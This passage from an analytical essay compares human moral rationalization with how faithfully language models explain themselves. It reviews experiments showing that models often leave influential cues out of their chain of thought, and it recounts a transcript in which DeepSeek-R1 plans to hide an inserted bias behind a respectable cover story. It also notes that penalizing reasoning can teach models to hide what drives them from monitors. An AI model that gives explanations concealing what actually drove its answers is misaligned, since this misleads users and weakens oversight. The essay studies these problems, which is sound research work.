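A model could write the same reasons whether or not they helped produce its verdict, but they are rationalizations only if they didn't. Haidt's claim that moral reasoning is mostly post hoc is also more about causes than timing, since people can silently rehearse their reasons before they announce anything.

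Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps, including an intermediate value of 0.8, and arrived at 4. When researchers traced the network's internal activity, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. Anyone who read only the text would have thought that the answer came from the 0.8.

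Written steps can also be wrong without affecting the answer. In another of their examples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13. It later adds 13 to the other two sides, rather than the 16 it had written, and gets the right perimeter.

Experimenters change one thing and see what else changes, because the text alone can't show what caused the verdict. They can add a cue to the prompt and check whether the reasons mention it, or edit the reasons and check whether the verdict changes.

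### Arguments and moral verdicts in people

Experimenters can't edit a person's private reasoning, but they can give the person an argument and see whether it changes the verdict. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, did this with a story about consensual incest between adult siblings, much like Haidt's story of Julie and Mark. Their 142 participants read either a strong or a weak argument in defence of the siblings, and some got extra time to think about it. The strong argument made people more accepting than the weak one did, but only when they had extra time.

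The difference between the good and bad arguments appeared only after reflection, as we would expect if people were weighing the arguments. This matters more than any shift in the average verdict. If people had simply given in to anyone who defended the siblings, the weak argument should have worked too. If the extra time had only let their disgust fade, they should have become more lenient whatever the argument.

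*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two larger, preregistered replications that did not reproduce the finding. Czech students had either no time or two minutes to reflect. Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time for reflection made a difference. Among 717, the strong argument had a very small effect, which was no greater in students who had time to think. The researchers conclude that the original effect either doesn't exist or depends on the sample or the setting.

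FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records two other failed attempts to replicate the 2012 paper. At least one was of a different experiment in that paper, in which people gave more utilitarian verdicts on moral dilemmas after solving puzzles designed to make them reflect. Studies of time pressure also disagree. According to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, time pressure has made people less utilitarian in some experiments and more utilitarian in others, and in some it has made no difference. That paper's main finding, stated in its title, is some evidence against Greene's view, which predicts that deliberation favours consequences over norms.

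These failures give Haidt some support, at least for shocking taboos. If people hardly change their verdicts on incest after two minutes with a good argument, their own reasoning probably doesn't change those verdicts much either. But Haidt picked such stories because people so rarely change their verdicts on them. And in the experiment by Stanley and colleagues, people judged acts more severely after thinking about harms that could have happened. So psychologists have not established how often a person's reasons produce their moral verdicts.

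### Adding a cue

*Language models don't always say what they think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the cue test for chains of thought. As Barez and colleagues describe it, one version reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Their chains of thought justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the ordering.

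Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a cue that had changed its answer in about 25 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39 percent. The chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a cue and then with each of six cues, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a cue as effective only if the model switched to that option. The five cues that consisted of added text were effective in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought relied on the cue. It found an acknowledgment in 69.7 percent of cases, ranging from 39.7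 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and his judge accepted more statements as acknowledgments. Such a rate therefore depends on the cue and the judge as well as the model. Young's own data show this, because he also classified every case by a second method, which searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

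| Cue | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
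| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most over the professor. The phrase search counted any mention of him, and models nearly always mentioned him. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed whether the reasoning depended on his opinion, and often found that it did not. The pharmacist's model could write, "You say reporting would feel disloyal, but what matters is that nobody came to harm." That sentence mentions the remark but denies that it mattered. If the remark did change the verdict, the rationale would be more misleading than one that left the remark out. The 7 rationales that mention the remark may therefore not all admit that it influenced the verdict.

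According to Claude Sonnet 4, models were least open about the supposed earlier answer and the professor, both of which Young classes as social pressure. The disloyalty remark is social pressure too. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. Perhaps models comment on cues that look suspicious, such as a stolen answer key, but not on cues that don't, such as a user's feelings about a colleague.

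The low rate for the earlier answer may be partly an artefact, though. That cue changed only 650 of 5,976 answers, and some of those might have changed anyway. After the sixth cue, which only reordered the options, 186 answers switched to the target. If 186 of the 650 also switched by chance, and none of those chains mentioned the cue, the rate among the other 464 would be about 50 percent instead of 35.5.

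Young also compared the chains of thought with the replies that users see. By a rough keyword count, 87.5 percent of the chains mentioned the cue, but only 28.6 percent of the replies did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young infers that the models recognize the influence and suppress it. But the prompt asked them to select exactly one option, and a reply that only names an option omits all reasons, not just the cue. The gap would be stronger evidence of suppression in moral advice, where the visible reply normally includes reasons. A model that mentioned the disloyalty remark in its chain of thought but told the user only about the clean record would resemble the students interviewed by Royzman and colleagues, who had reasons they didn't give the interviewer.

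### How many verdicts the remark decided

In the pharmacist case, 7 of 75 rationales (9 percent) mention the remark. That percentage would be the disclosure rate only if the remark had caused all 75 verdicts, but the model also advised against reporting in 40 of 100 runs without the remark.

Let *a* be the number of runs in which the remark turned "report" into "do not report", and *b* the number in which it did the opposite, perhaps because the user's reluctance made the model more cautious. Then

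40 + *a* − *b* = 75, so *a* = 35 + *b*

If the remark never worked in the opposite direction, *b* is 0 and the remark decided 35 of the 75 verdicts. Since only 25 runs ended in "report", *b* can't be more than 25, so *a* lies between 35 and 60.

Even if all 7 mentions fall in runs that the remark decided, at least 28 rationales leave out a deciding cause, so the disclosure rate among those runs is at most 7 in 35, or 20 percent. It could be zero if all 7 mentions fall in runs that would have ended in "do not report" anyway. The true rate could therefore be less than half the simple count's 9 percent, or more than double it.

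In up to 40 of the 75 runs, the remark did not change the verdict. In those runs, a rationale can leave out the remark without omitting a deciding cause, and the explanation "I advised this because you would find it disloyal" is false. A model trained to say that every cue influenced its verdict would give many such false explanations.

The difference of 35 is an estimate, and with 100 runs in each condition, its 95 percent confidence interval is about 22 to 48. At the lower end, the minimum number of rationales that omit a deciding cause falls from 28 to 15, so a serious test would need more runs. The same applies to the retired pharmacist, whose numbers are identical.

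The calculation also doesn't show that the 28 rationales are rationalizations. The remark may have influenced the verdicts through the stated reasons, as the professor hint did in Zaman and Srivastava's experiment.

### What an incomplete chain of thought is good for

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be informative even if it omits a cue, and the blogger nostalgebraist has made a similar argument. As Young describes the distinction, a chain of thought that is useful for monitoring only has to vary with the behaviour the monitor is looking for, without meeting the very strict standard of mirroring everything the network computes.

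In some cases, there is good reason to expect the stated reasons to produce the verdict. As Korbak and colleagues pointed out, a model has to use its written text to carry out a long series of dependent steps. A remark about disloyalty needs no working out, so it can shift the verdict without being mentioned. But if the model advised against reporting because it had worked out, from a staff rota in the prompt, that an inquiry would also expose the user, it would probably have to write some of that down. Most cue experiments use one-sentence hints that state the answer, which makes it easy for the model to use them without mentioning them.

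This reply is enough for someone who monitors a model for elaborate plans and can tolerate the omission of small nudges, but not for a user who wants to know whether their own remark swayed the advice. Barez and colleagues accept that cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness but still consider any notable amount of it dangerous. Chen and colleagues give this view some support. After models had learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 percent of cases, although by then it was a habit rather than an occasional nudge.

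### Editing the chain of thought

A cue test shows that something in the prompt affected the answer, but not whether the written reasoning did. In *Measuring faithfulness in chain-of-thought reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and rewording steps, then checking whether Claude models changed their answers. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, the answer didn't depend on that half. The effect of these edits varied a great deal between tasks.

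Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, offer an explanation for this variation. They took a model's correct multi-step answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the change, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. Only a wrong answer suggests that the written step controlled the result.

After changes to its written reasoning, Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, went on to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school maths problems, 22.3 percent on questions about academic subjects and 40.9 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 percent. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate on all three and followed the changes more often, in 12.4, 62.8 and 65.5 percent of cases. A model's answer seems to depend more on the written reasoning when the model is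 less able to solve the problem without it.

Jia and Mu had altered numbers in the maths problems but inserted false statements in the others, so the comparison between sets was not quite fair. They therefore made the same kind of numerical change in hard arithmetic. The change led Gemma to a wrong answer in 64.5 percent of cases, compared with 3.9 percent in school maths. They also had two people check a sample of the labels, which showed that some answers marked wrong on the hard reasoning tasks had been scored incorrectly. In a random part of the sample, the two people judged that changes led to errors in 0 percent of cases for school maths, 15 percent for academic subjects and 24 percent for hard reasoning. The sets stayed in the same order, but the differences between them were smaller.

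Later changes had less effect than earlier ones. A change a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to a wrong answer in 33.5 percent of cases, compared with 22.5 percent for a change three quarters of the way through. This is consistent with the model gradually settling on an answer, although an early mistake can also affect more of the later steps.

The third model, a small one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, followed the changes much less often, in 2.7 to 16.8 percent of cases. Jia and Mu think its training taught it to check its own steps. If so, larger reasoning models may also resist such changes. That wouldn't mean their reasoning had no effect on their answers, because a model that notices and corrects an altered step is still using its reasoning.

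These results are hard to transfer to moral verdicts, which have no agreed right answers and so can't be ranked in difficulty by accuracy. A possible substitute is how evenly a model's verdicts split. In the pharmacist case without the remark, the model answers "do not report" in 40 of 100 runs, so new reasons could plausibly change the verdict. If a model condemned something in all 100 runs, an experimenter could perhaps replace all its reasons and get the same verdict. That would be the closest thing in a model to moral dumbfounding, though without the puzzlement that Haidt's participants expressed.

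An editing test can show that a model's verdict depends on its chain of thought without showing that the original reasons produced the original verdict. Suppose an experimenter replaces a paragraph on the clean record with one on patient safety, and the model switches from "do not report" to "report". The original paragraph may still have added nothing, because the model may have been likely to answer "do not report" without it. To find out, the experimenter would also have to delete the paragraph without replacing it and see how often the model still answered "do not report".

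A verdict that stays the same after an edit to the stated reasons also has more than one possible explanation. The model may have ignored those reasons, or it may have reached the original reasons again by internal computation. Jia and Mu therefore claim only to measure whether the text constrains the answer. A chain of thought that has no effect on the answer could still accurately describe what the network did.

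### Putting a reason into the model's reasoning

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two tests in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They inserted a reason into a model's chain of thought and later asked the model to explain the result. Their 50 questions were requests for lists, unrelated to morality. One was for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and Einstein normally appeared in over 99 percent of the answers.

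The inserted text, written in the first person, instructed the model to leave out the expected item. In the extreme version, the reason for avoiding Einstein was that he was human and the model hated humans. In the plausible version, the reason was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Three models answered each question 100 times in each condition, for a total of 45,000 runs, including 15,000 with nothing inserted. After the list, the experimenters asked why the model hadn't mentioned the item. They counted an answer as an admission only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

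| Model | Fall in inclusion, extreme reason | Fall in inclusion, plausible reason | Admitted the extreme reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3 points | 56.1 points | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.7 points | 92.7 points | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.8 points | 85.7 points | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models usually followed the inserted text, so the chain of thought clearly affected their answers. But the text contained a decision as well as a reason. "I must avoid Einstein" determines what the list will leave out, whatever reason follows. DeepSeek-R1 even left out the item more often for the absurd reason than for the sensible one, perhaps because the absurd version used capital letters and repeated the ban. The experiment therefore shows that models carry out decisions written into their reasoning. To show that the reasons matter, an experimenter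 would have to insert only the claim about pseudoscience and see whether the model still left Einstein out.

When the models explained themselves, they often gave reasons such as a wish to cover a variety of scientific fields. This could be innocent if the inserted text had been removed before the follow-up question, since a model can't report a reason that is no longer in its context. Hao and colleagues don't say whether the text remained, but their results suggest that it did for at least some models. Qwen3-235B gave the plausible reason, that Einstein was missing because of pseudoscience, in 70.9 percent of its explanations, and it is unlikely to have guessed this so often. In one printed transcript, DeepSeek-R1 also refers to its earlier "personal resentment toward humanity" while preparing its explanation.

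It is also unclear which runs the admission rates cover. Hao and colleagues first say they asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing from the list, but later say they asked it in all 30,000 runs with inserted text. DeepSeek-R1 still included the item in 43.6 percent of the runs with a plausible reason. If they also asked the question in those runs, where it made no sense, the admission rate among the real omissions could be as high as 63 percent instead of 35.3. The same correction would raise the rate for the extreme reason only from 5.1 to about 7 percent, so the model would still rarely admit hatred of humans.

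Explanations that leave out the inserted reason seem to fit the definition of rationalization well, because something else led the model to drop Einstein and the talk of varied fields came afterwards. But rationalizers believe what they say. In the transcript with the resentment, the model writes "I can't reveal that irrational bias" and plans a respectable story about when Einstein did his main work, which we would call lying in a person. A second transcript is closer to what Haidt describes, because the model treats the omission as a deliberate provocation and looks for ways to justify it without planning to hide a worse reason. The instructions in both transcripts may have encouraged secrecy, since they told the model that its reasoning was private and that the user could not see it without permission.

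Hao and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Qwen3-8B while it explained its omissions. The activity resembled a pattern associated with flattering the user more than patterns associated with dishonesty or malice. The highest correlations across the 50 items were 0.56 for flattery and 0.41 for dishonesty. Because these are peak values from the smallest of the three models, they are weak evidence about how the explanations came about.

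A case study with DeepSeek-R1 suggests that where a reason appears affects whether the model acknowledges it. When the experimenters put the hateful text into the user's message, the model openly explained that the user had told it to leave the person out. When they put the same text into the chain of thought, the model adopted the decision as its own and gave the user a different reason. If this holds more generally, a model should be able to acknowledge the disloyalty remark fairly easily, because the user made it. However, the case study used an explicit order rather than a remark about feelings.

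### Trolley problems

Samway and colleagues compared the moral reasons language models wrote before a decision with those they wrote after it. They gave the models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups, and varied the size of the groups and the age, gender, fitness and social status of the people in them. The models had to reason before deciding in half the design and decide before giving reasons in the other half. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight of them consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight deontological, such as treating everyone as equal.

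Whether the models gave their reasons before or after deciding made less difference than a summary in words suggests. The reasons written before the decision were nearly balanced, with the share of consequentialist reasons exceeding the share of deontological ones by about 5 percentage points on average. The reasons written afterwards leaned clearly towards consequences, with a gap of 23 points.

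The models' decisions changed as well. Samway and colleagues scored how often a model saved the larger group, from 0 for never to 1 for always. The average was 0.64 when models decided first and 0.79 when they reasoned first. The two sets of reasons are therefore partly for different decisions, and comparing them doesn't isolate what happens when a model explains a fixed verdict.

The models saved more lives when they reasoned first, even though they then relied less on consequentialist reasons. The way the reasons were classified may partly explain this. Equality counts as a deontological reason, but models that often appealed to it also tended to save the larger group. If every life has equal value, five lives outweigh one. So classifying a reason as deontological or consequentialist doesn't reliably show which verdict it supports.

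Samway and colleagues found that reasons written before the decision were more strongly correlated with the models' choices than reasons written afterwards. They suggest that a chain of thought gives a more faithful picture than a later explanation, but say they can't establish causality. The correlations compare whole models, so they don't show that the reasons produced the choice in any single run. A model may both mention the number of lives often and save the larger group often because it is more capable, or because its training encouraged both habits.

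A correlation within single runs wouldn't show that the stated reason caused the decision either. A network that already favours the larger group will tend to write about the number of lives and then choose the larger group, just as the network with the hint wrote 0.8 and then 4. To test whether the sentence about the number of lives affects the decision, an experimenter would have to keep the dilemma the same, replace that sentence with one about how vulnerable the lone person is, and count how many decisions changed. If few did, the original sentence probably didn't cause the decision.

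The order of reasoning and deciding provides better evidence because the experimenters varied it themselves. Asking for reasons first raised the average score by 0.15, so either writing the reasons or the instruction to think step by step affected the decisions. Six models trained to reason at length also saved the larger group more often than similar models without that training, though the two groups also differ in other ways. These results don't identify which reasons mattered, but they count against the idea that models' moral reasoning has no effect on their decisions.

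The closest human experiment gave people extra time to think about an argument, but in the larger Czech replications the extra time had no detectable effect. Incest and runaway cars are very different subjects, and argument may do little to change a strong intuition about either. Still, the evidence so far that reasoning first changes a model's moral verdicts is stronger than the evidence that reflection changes a person's.

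## Why these reasons and not others

The retired pharmacist explains her advice by talking about a clean record and a quiet word. She could have said that she likes the caller, or that he had told her reporting would feel disloyal. The second explanation might be true, but neither would sound like a good reason to leave a dispensing error unreported. The model in the invented case selects its reasons in much the same way.

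Psychologists usually attribute a person's choice of reasons to what the person wants. For a model, the obvious explanation to consider is training, which makes some kinds of text more probable than others.

### Wanting a conclusion

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Both kinds of goal affect which memories, beliefs and rules the person uses. Students who want to believe that they will do well may remember their successes more readily than their failures, and may come up with a theory that their type of personality leads to success.

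People can't believe whatever they like, though. In Kunda's account, they try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't. They don't notice that their search was one-sided, or that with a different goal they might have argued for the opposite. An experiment by Peter Ditto and colleagues, which the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber describe in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), fits this account. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper whose colour supposedly showed whether they had an enzyme deficiency. When the experimenters asked about events in their medical history that could have affected the test, those who got the unwelcome result listed more than the other participants did, rather than simply dismissing the result.

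Experimenters often create an accuracy goal by telling participants that they will have to justify their judgments to others. These participants rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But in Philip Tetlock's experiments, this worked only if participants were told before they saw the evidence. So the adviser might weigh the case differently if she knew from the start that a disciplinary board would read her reasons, but her verdict would probably stay the same if she found out after hearing the case.

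Critics in the 1970s had argued that such results could occur without any motive. People might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions seem more likely given what they already believe. A student with good marks, for instance, has reason to expect more of them. Kunda answered by describing how motives could work through ordinary thinking, by affecting what people remember and which rules they apply. The critics' explanation could also apply to models, because training certainly gives them expectations about what text comes next, whether or not it gives them wishes.

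### Chip and Tyrone

In *The motivated use of moral principles* (2009), Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues tested motivated reasoning with a version of the footbridge dilemma. They asked 88 students in California about someone who throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. For half the students, the victim was Tyrone Payton and the 100 were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the rest, he was Chip Ellsworth III and the 100 were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The story didn't mention race. The students rated the act and their agreement with general principles, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save more people.

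Liberal students were more willing to accept the sacrifice, and the principle behind it, when the victim was Chip. If the names had made no difference, a gap this large would appear in about two of every thousand experiments. More conservative students showed no reliable difference. The same pattern appeared among 176 students and other adults who read about an overcrowded lifeboat, in versions that differed only in the victim's name. When asked, 92 percent of the non-students in this group said they would not have answered differently if the victim had been of another race.

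In a study of 144 students early in the Iraq war, conservatives accepted unintended civilian deaths more readily when the victims were Iraqi than when they were American, while liberals showed no reliable difference.

Uhlmann and colleagues predicted from participants' politics who would apply which principle selectively, so their results show more than the effect of an irrelevant feature on the verdicts. But they inferred the motive, that liberals were especially averse to anti-Black prejudice, without measuring it. Some liberals might openly defend a different standard for each race, perhaps because of past injustice.

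To check this, the researchers gave 38 students both trolley stories in turn. The students' first and second answers had a correlation of 0.98, and every student said that race should not count. So the students didn't endorse a double standard. It is harder to tell whether they had failed to notice the effect of race. Someone who had noticed it and wanted to hide it would also have answered consistently. One student wrote that race was unimportant "unless you are a racist", which suggests that admitting its influence would have been embarrassing.

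### Reasons for an audience

Kunda's account doesn't explain why people build a case for a belief when they could simply believe what they want. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, argue that reasoning evolved for dealing with other people. People depend on cooperation and choose partners by reputation, so they need to justify what they do. They also need arguments to persuade listeners who don't trust them enough to take their word.

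This theory predicts that people will be biased when they produce reasons and more careful when they evaluate other people's. A speaker gains little from arguing against herself. She can also start with a fairly weak reason, because she can look for a better one if the listener objects. Mercier and Sperber therefore call the production of reasons "lazy". They are more optimistic than Haidt that listeners can recognize a good argument and change their minds, even on moral questions.

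On this view, the adviser talks about the clean record because another pharmacist might accept it as a justification. She leaves out "You would have felt bad" because it would make her look weak. Nisbett and Wilson would say she leaves it out because it doesn't seem like a plausible cause of professional advice. The two explanations make different predictions when something is a plausible cause but a poor justification, such as fondness for the caller. People should mention the fondness if they are just guessing at causes, but leave it out if they are protecting their reputation.

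People also protect their opinion of themselves. Mercier and Sperber describe a 2008 experiment by Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno, in which participants could give themselves a short, pleasant task and leave a long, hard one to someone else. Those who did so rated their conduct as fairer than the people left with the hard task rated it. The difference disappeared when participants were distracted while judging. This suggests that excusing oneself takes mental effort, and that people can reach a less flattering judgment without it.

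Mercier and Sperber use "function" in the biological sense, to mean the effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. If justification protects reputation, that effect can explain why people justify themselves, even if the adviser never thinks about her reputation.

### What each stage of training rewards

Developers usually start with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of mostly human text. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable, without using a reward. In a rationale, this favours whatever a human writer would have written. If writers tend to leave out what really swayed them, a network that also leaves it out will predict their text better. Pretraining can't favour accuracy about the model's own verdicts, because the model hasn't given any yet.

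In preference training, people or other models compare replies, and training then makes the preferred kind more probable. A rater can judge whether a clean record is relevant and whether the advice is sensible. But no rater can tell from one reply that the disloyalty remark raised "do not report" from 40 to 75 in 100, because measuring that change takes 200 runs. The explanation "I leaned this way because you would find reporting disloyal" might be accurate and still be rated below a paragraph about compassion and patient safety.

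*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026) argues that raters favour replies about human rights, universal principles and avoiding harm. If so, models would learn to discuss moral dilemmas in these terms, whether or not such principles affect their choices. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment by Basile Garcia and colleagues, in which human evaluators preferred language models' moral judgments to people's.

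In preference training, as in Mercier and Sperber's theory of reasoning, an audience determines which reasons survive. But a rater who only picks the better reply doesn't argue back, so the model is under less pressure to replace a weak reason with a stronger one.

The next stage is often reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and a program scores the answer, for example by checking a mathematical result. This rewards reasoning that helps the model reach the right answer, so it can encourage causal faithfulness, but it doesn't require the chain of thought to mention everything that influenced the result. Moral advice also has no answer key. Developers have to score it in another way, such as by its agreement with a written policy or by another model's rating, and a grader can't tell from the advice alone what caused it.

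Developers could grade the chain of thought too, and penalize reasoning that looks bad. But a model may then learn to hide the reasoning that drives its behaviour and keep behaving the same way. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, cite work by Bowen Baker and colleagues that found this. In the pharmacist case, a penalty for writing "the user would dislike it" might remove the sentence without changing the 75 verdicts. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. But it has admitted that graders had seen it in some of the training of recent models, which Redwood Research discusses in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

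### Rewarding accuracy about causes

None of these usual stages compares a rationale with what produced the verdict. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes an experimental method that does. The researchers give a model a prompt with and without an added factor. Let *I* mean that the factor changed the decision, and *M* that the explanation mentions it. The reward is

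r = 1 if *M* and *I* are both true or both false, and r = 0 otherwise

Mentioning a factor that made no difference therefore doesn't raise the model's score. But the model can also improve its score without learning anything about itself. If the disloyalty remark stopped affecting its verdict and its explanations never mentioned the remark, the model would get the full reward every time. That might be the best result for the user, but it would not make the model any better at explaining the influences that remain.

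Random sampling causes another difficulty. In the pharmacist case, the model answers "do not report" with a probability of 0.4 without the remark and 0.75 with it. If the experimenter runs each version once, the two verdicts differ with probability

0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.55

Even if an added sentence had no effect, a pair of sampled runs with and without it would give different verdicts with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A single pair would therefore hardly distinguish an important cue from an irrelevant sentence. The method works better when the model's decisions vary little from run to run, or when the experimenter averages over many runs.

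In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers estimated, without comparing runs, which word had most influenced a model's classification of a short text. They then trained models on explanations built around that word. They call these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because they had no fully faithful ones to train on. The classification tasks, such as deciding whether a message was positive or negative, were much simpler than giving moral advice.

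People hardly ever get this kind of feedback either. Nobody tells the retired pharmacist that she gives different advice to callers who mention disloyalty. So she, like the model, is not rewarded for accuracy, although an experimenter can change this much more easily for the model.

### The vocabulary of the highest stages

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* examined which moral reasons models give after all this training. It used Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which classify people by how they justify a moral choice. The stages come in pairs, and the pharmacist case can illustrate them:

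- In stages 1 and 2, people appeal to punishment or self-interest. ("You could lose your job if you cover for him.")
- In stages 3 and 4, they appeal to other people's expectations, and then to rules and social order. ("A good colleague wouldn't report him", or "The regulations require a report.")
- In stages 5 and 6, they appeal to rights and agreements that could justify the rules themselves, and then to universal ethical principles. ("Every patient is owed an honest account of what went wrong.")

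The researchers gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz, the trolley problem and a doctor who must decide whether to tell a patient the truth. They collected more than 600 responses, and another model assigned each one to a stage.

| Stage | Model responses | Typical figure for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
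| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

86 percent of the models' responses were in the top two stages, compared with about 20 percent for people. Larger models scored slightly higher, but every model averaged between 5 and 6, including the smallest, Ministral 8B, which averaged 5.17. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

The averages also varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a stolen food case to 5.61 for the trolley problem. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* infers that the models weren't responding to the particular problems. This conclusion is too strong, because an argument about a broken promise and one about a lifeboat can differ even if both appeal to universal principles.

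In most models, reasons and choices were associated. The association was 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). When a model gives high-stage reasons for a low-stage choice, the researchers call the gap "moral decoupling". It was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. The researchers found it even when no user was putting pressure on the model.

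The pharmacist's model would show something similar if a remark about loyalty, a stage 3 consideration, changed its verdict and it then wrote about what every patient is owed. But a stage is hard to infer from a choice alone, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasoning, and people at any stage can decide that Heinz should steal the drug. A choice that looks like stage 3 may therefore follow from a stage 6 argument.

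Using models as judges is another weakness. The researchers compared three judges, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3, whose average scores ranged only from 5.35 to 5.47. But preference training had shaped all three judges too, so they might all give high scores to the same impressive vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge this and say that future work should check the scores against human ones. They also admit that the highest stages closely resemble what preference training aims for, so a high score may partly reflect this overlap. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the models' divergence from the human pattern, with a range of 0.20 to 0.76 in one place and values above 0.60 for every model in another.

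The researchers propose that preference training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it in people. They call this "moral ventriloquism". A model trained mainly for programming used a sparser moral vocabulary and scored lower, which gives the idea some support. But they acknowledge that tests of behaviour can't establish what goes on inside the models.

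### Whether a model has anything to protect

People who rationalize believe their reasons, and they have something to protect, such as a friendship, a political commitment or their opinion of themselves. A model may have neither beliefs nor a stake in the outcome. If so, its 68 silent rationales are neither rationalizations nor lies, even if they resemble both. Advice based on human motives might also fail when applied to a model. Reassuring the adviser that nobody will think less of her could make her more candid, but a model may have no such worry to relieve.

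One reply is that selection by reward can explain a rationale in the way a motive would. Under Mercier and Sperber's biological definition of function, an effect can be a function without anyone wanting it. If training made a certain kind of rationale more common because raters preferred it, then pleasing raters explains why the model writes it, whether or not the model wants to please anyone.

Howe and Carroll's experiment shows how this could work. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, by rewarding particular choices, such as a smaller payment now over a larger one later. They then gave it written principles that favoured the opposite choice. As training went on, the model followed the principles less often and increasingly twisted them to support the choice it had learned. The reward determined which side a model argued for. Models trained to prefer safe options argued for safety under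 principles that favoured risk, and models trained to prefer risk did the reverse.

Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, in Kunda's sense, and distinguish it from unfaithfulness, since one-sided reasoning can accurately record how a model reached its answer. Another model scored how motivated the reasoning was, from 1 to 5. One of the researchers checked 50 examples, giving the same score as that model on 27 and coming within one point on 46. In the main version, the prompt told the model to give the answer it thought correct before considering the principles, which may have encouraged it to defend that answer. Without this instruction, the trend usually remained but was less smooth.

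Critics of motivated reasoning could reply, as they did about people, that the reasoning can be explained without assuming the model wants a particular conclusion. Training made one answer very probable, and the prompt required compliance with the principles, so the most likely text to connect the two is an argument that the answer complies. A stricter test would use Kunda's claim that people give up the conclusion they want when they can't justify it. If a model kept its trained answer after an experimenter had ruled out every available justification, its behaviour would look more like a habit than like motivated reasoning in people.

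Reward also resembles evolution more than it resembles a person's motive. Evolution may explain why everyone can justify themselves, but liberals and conservatives used that ability to protect different people, depending on what they cared about when they answered. A model's training, by contrast, is already over when a user asks for advice.

Still, a trained tendency can respond to the present situation. If raters rewarded agreement with users, a remark about disloyalty indicates which advice this user would welcome, and another user's remark could lead the model to give the opposite advice. In Haidt's comparison of moral reasoning to a lawyer, the client would then be the user. The model's explanations could therefore function like human rationalizations without any concern for the user.

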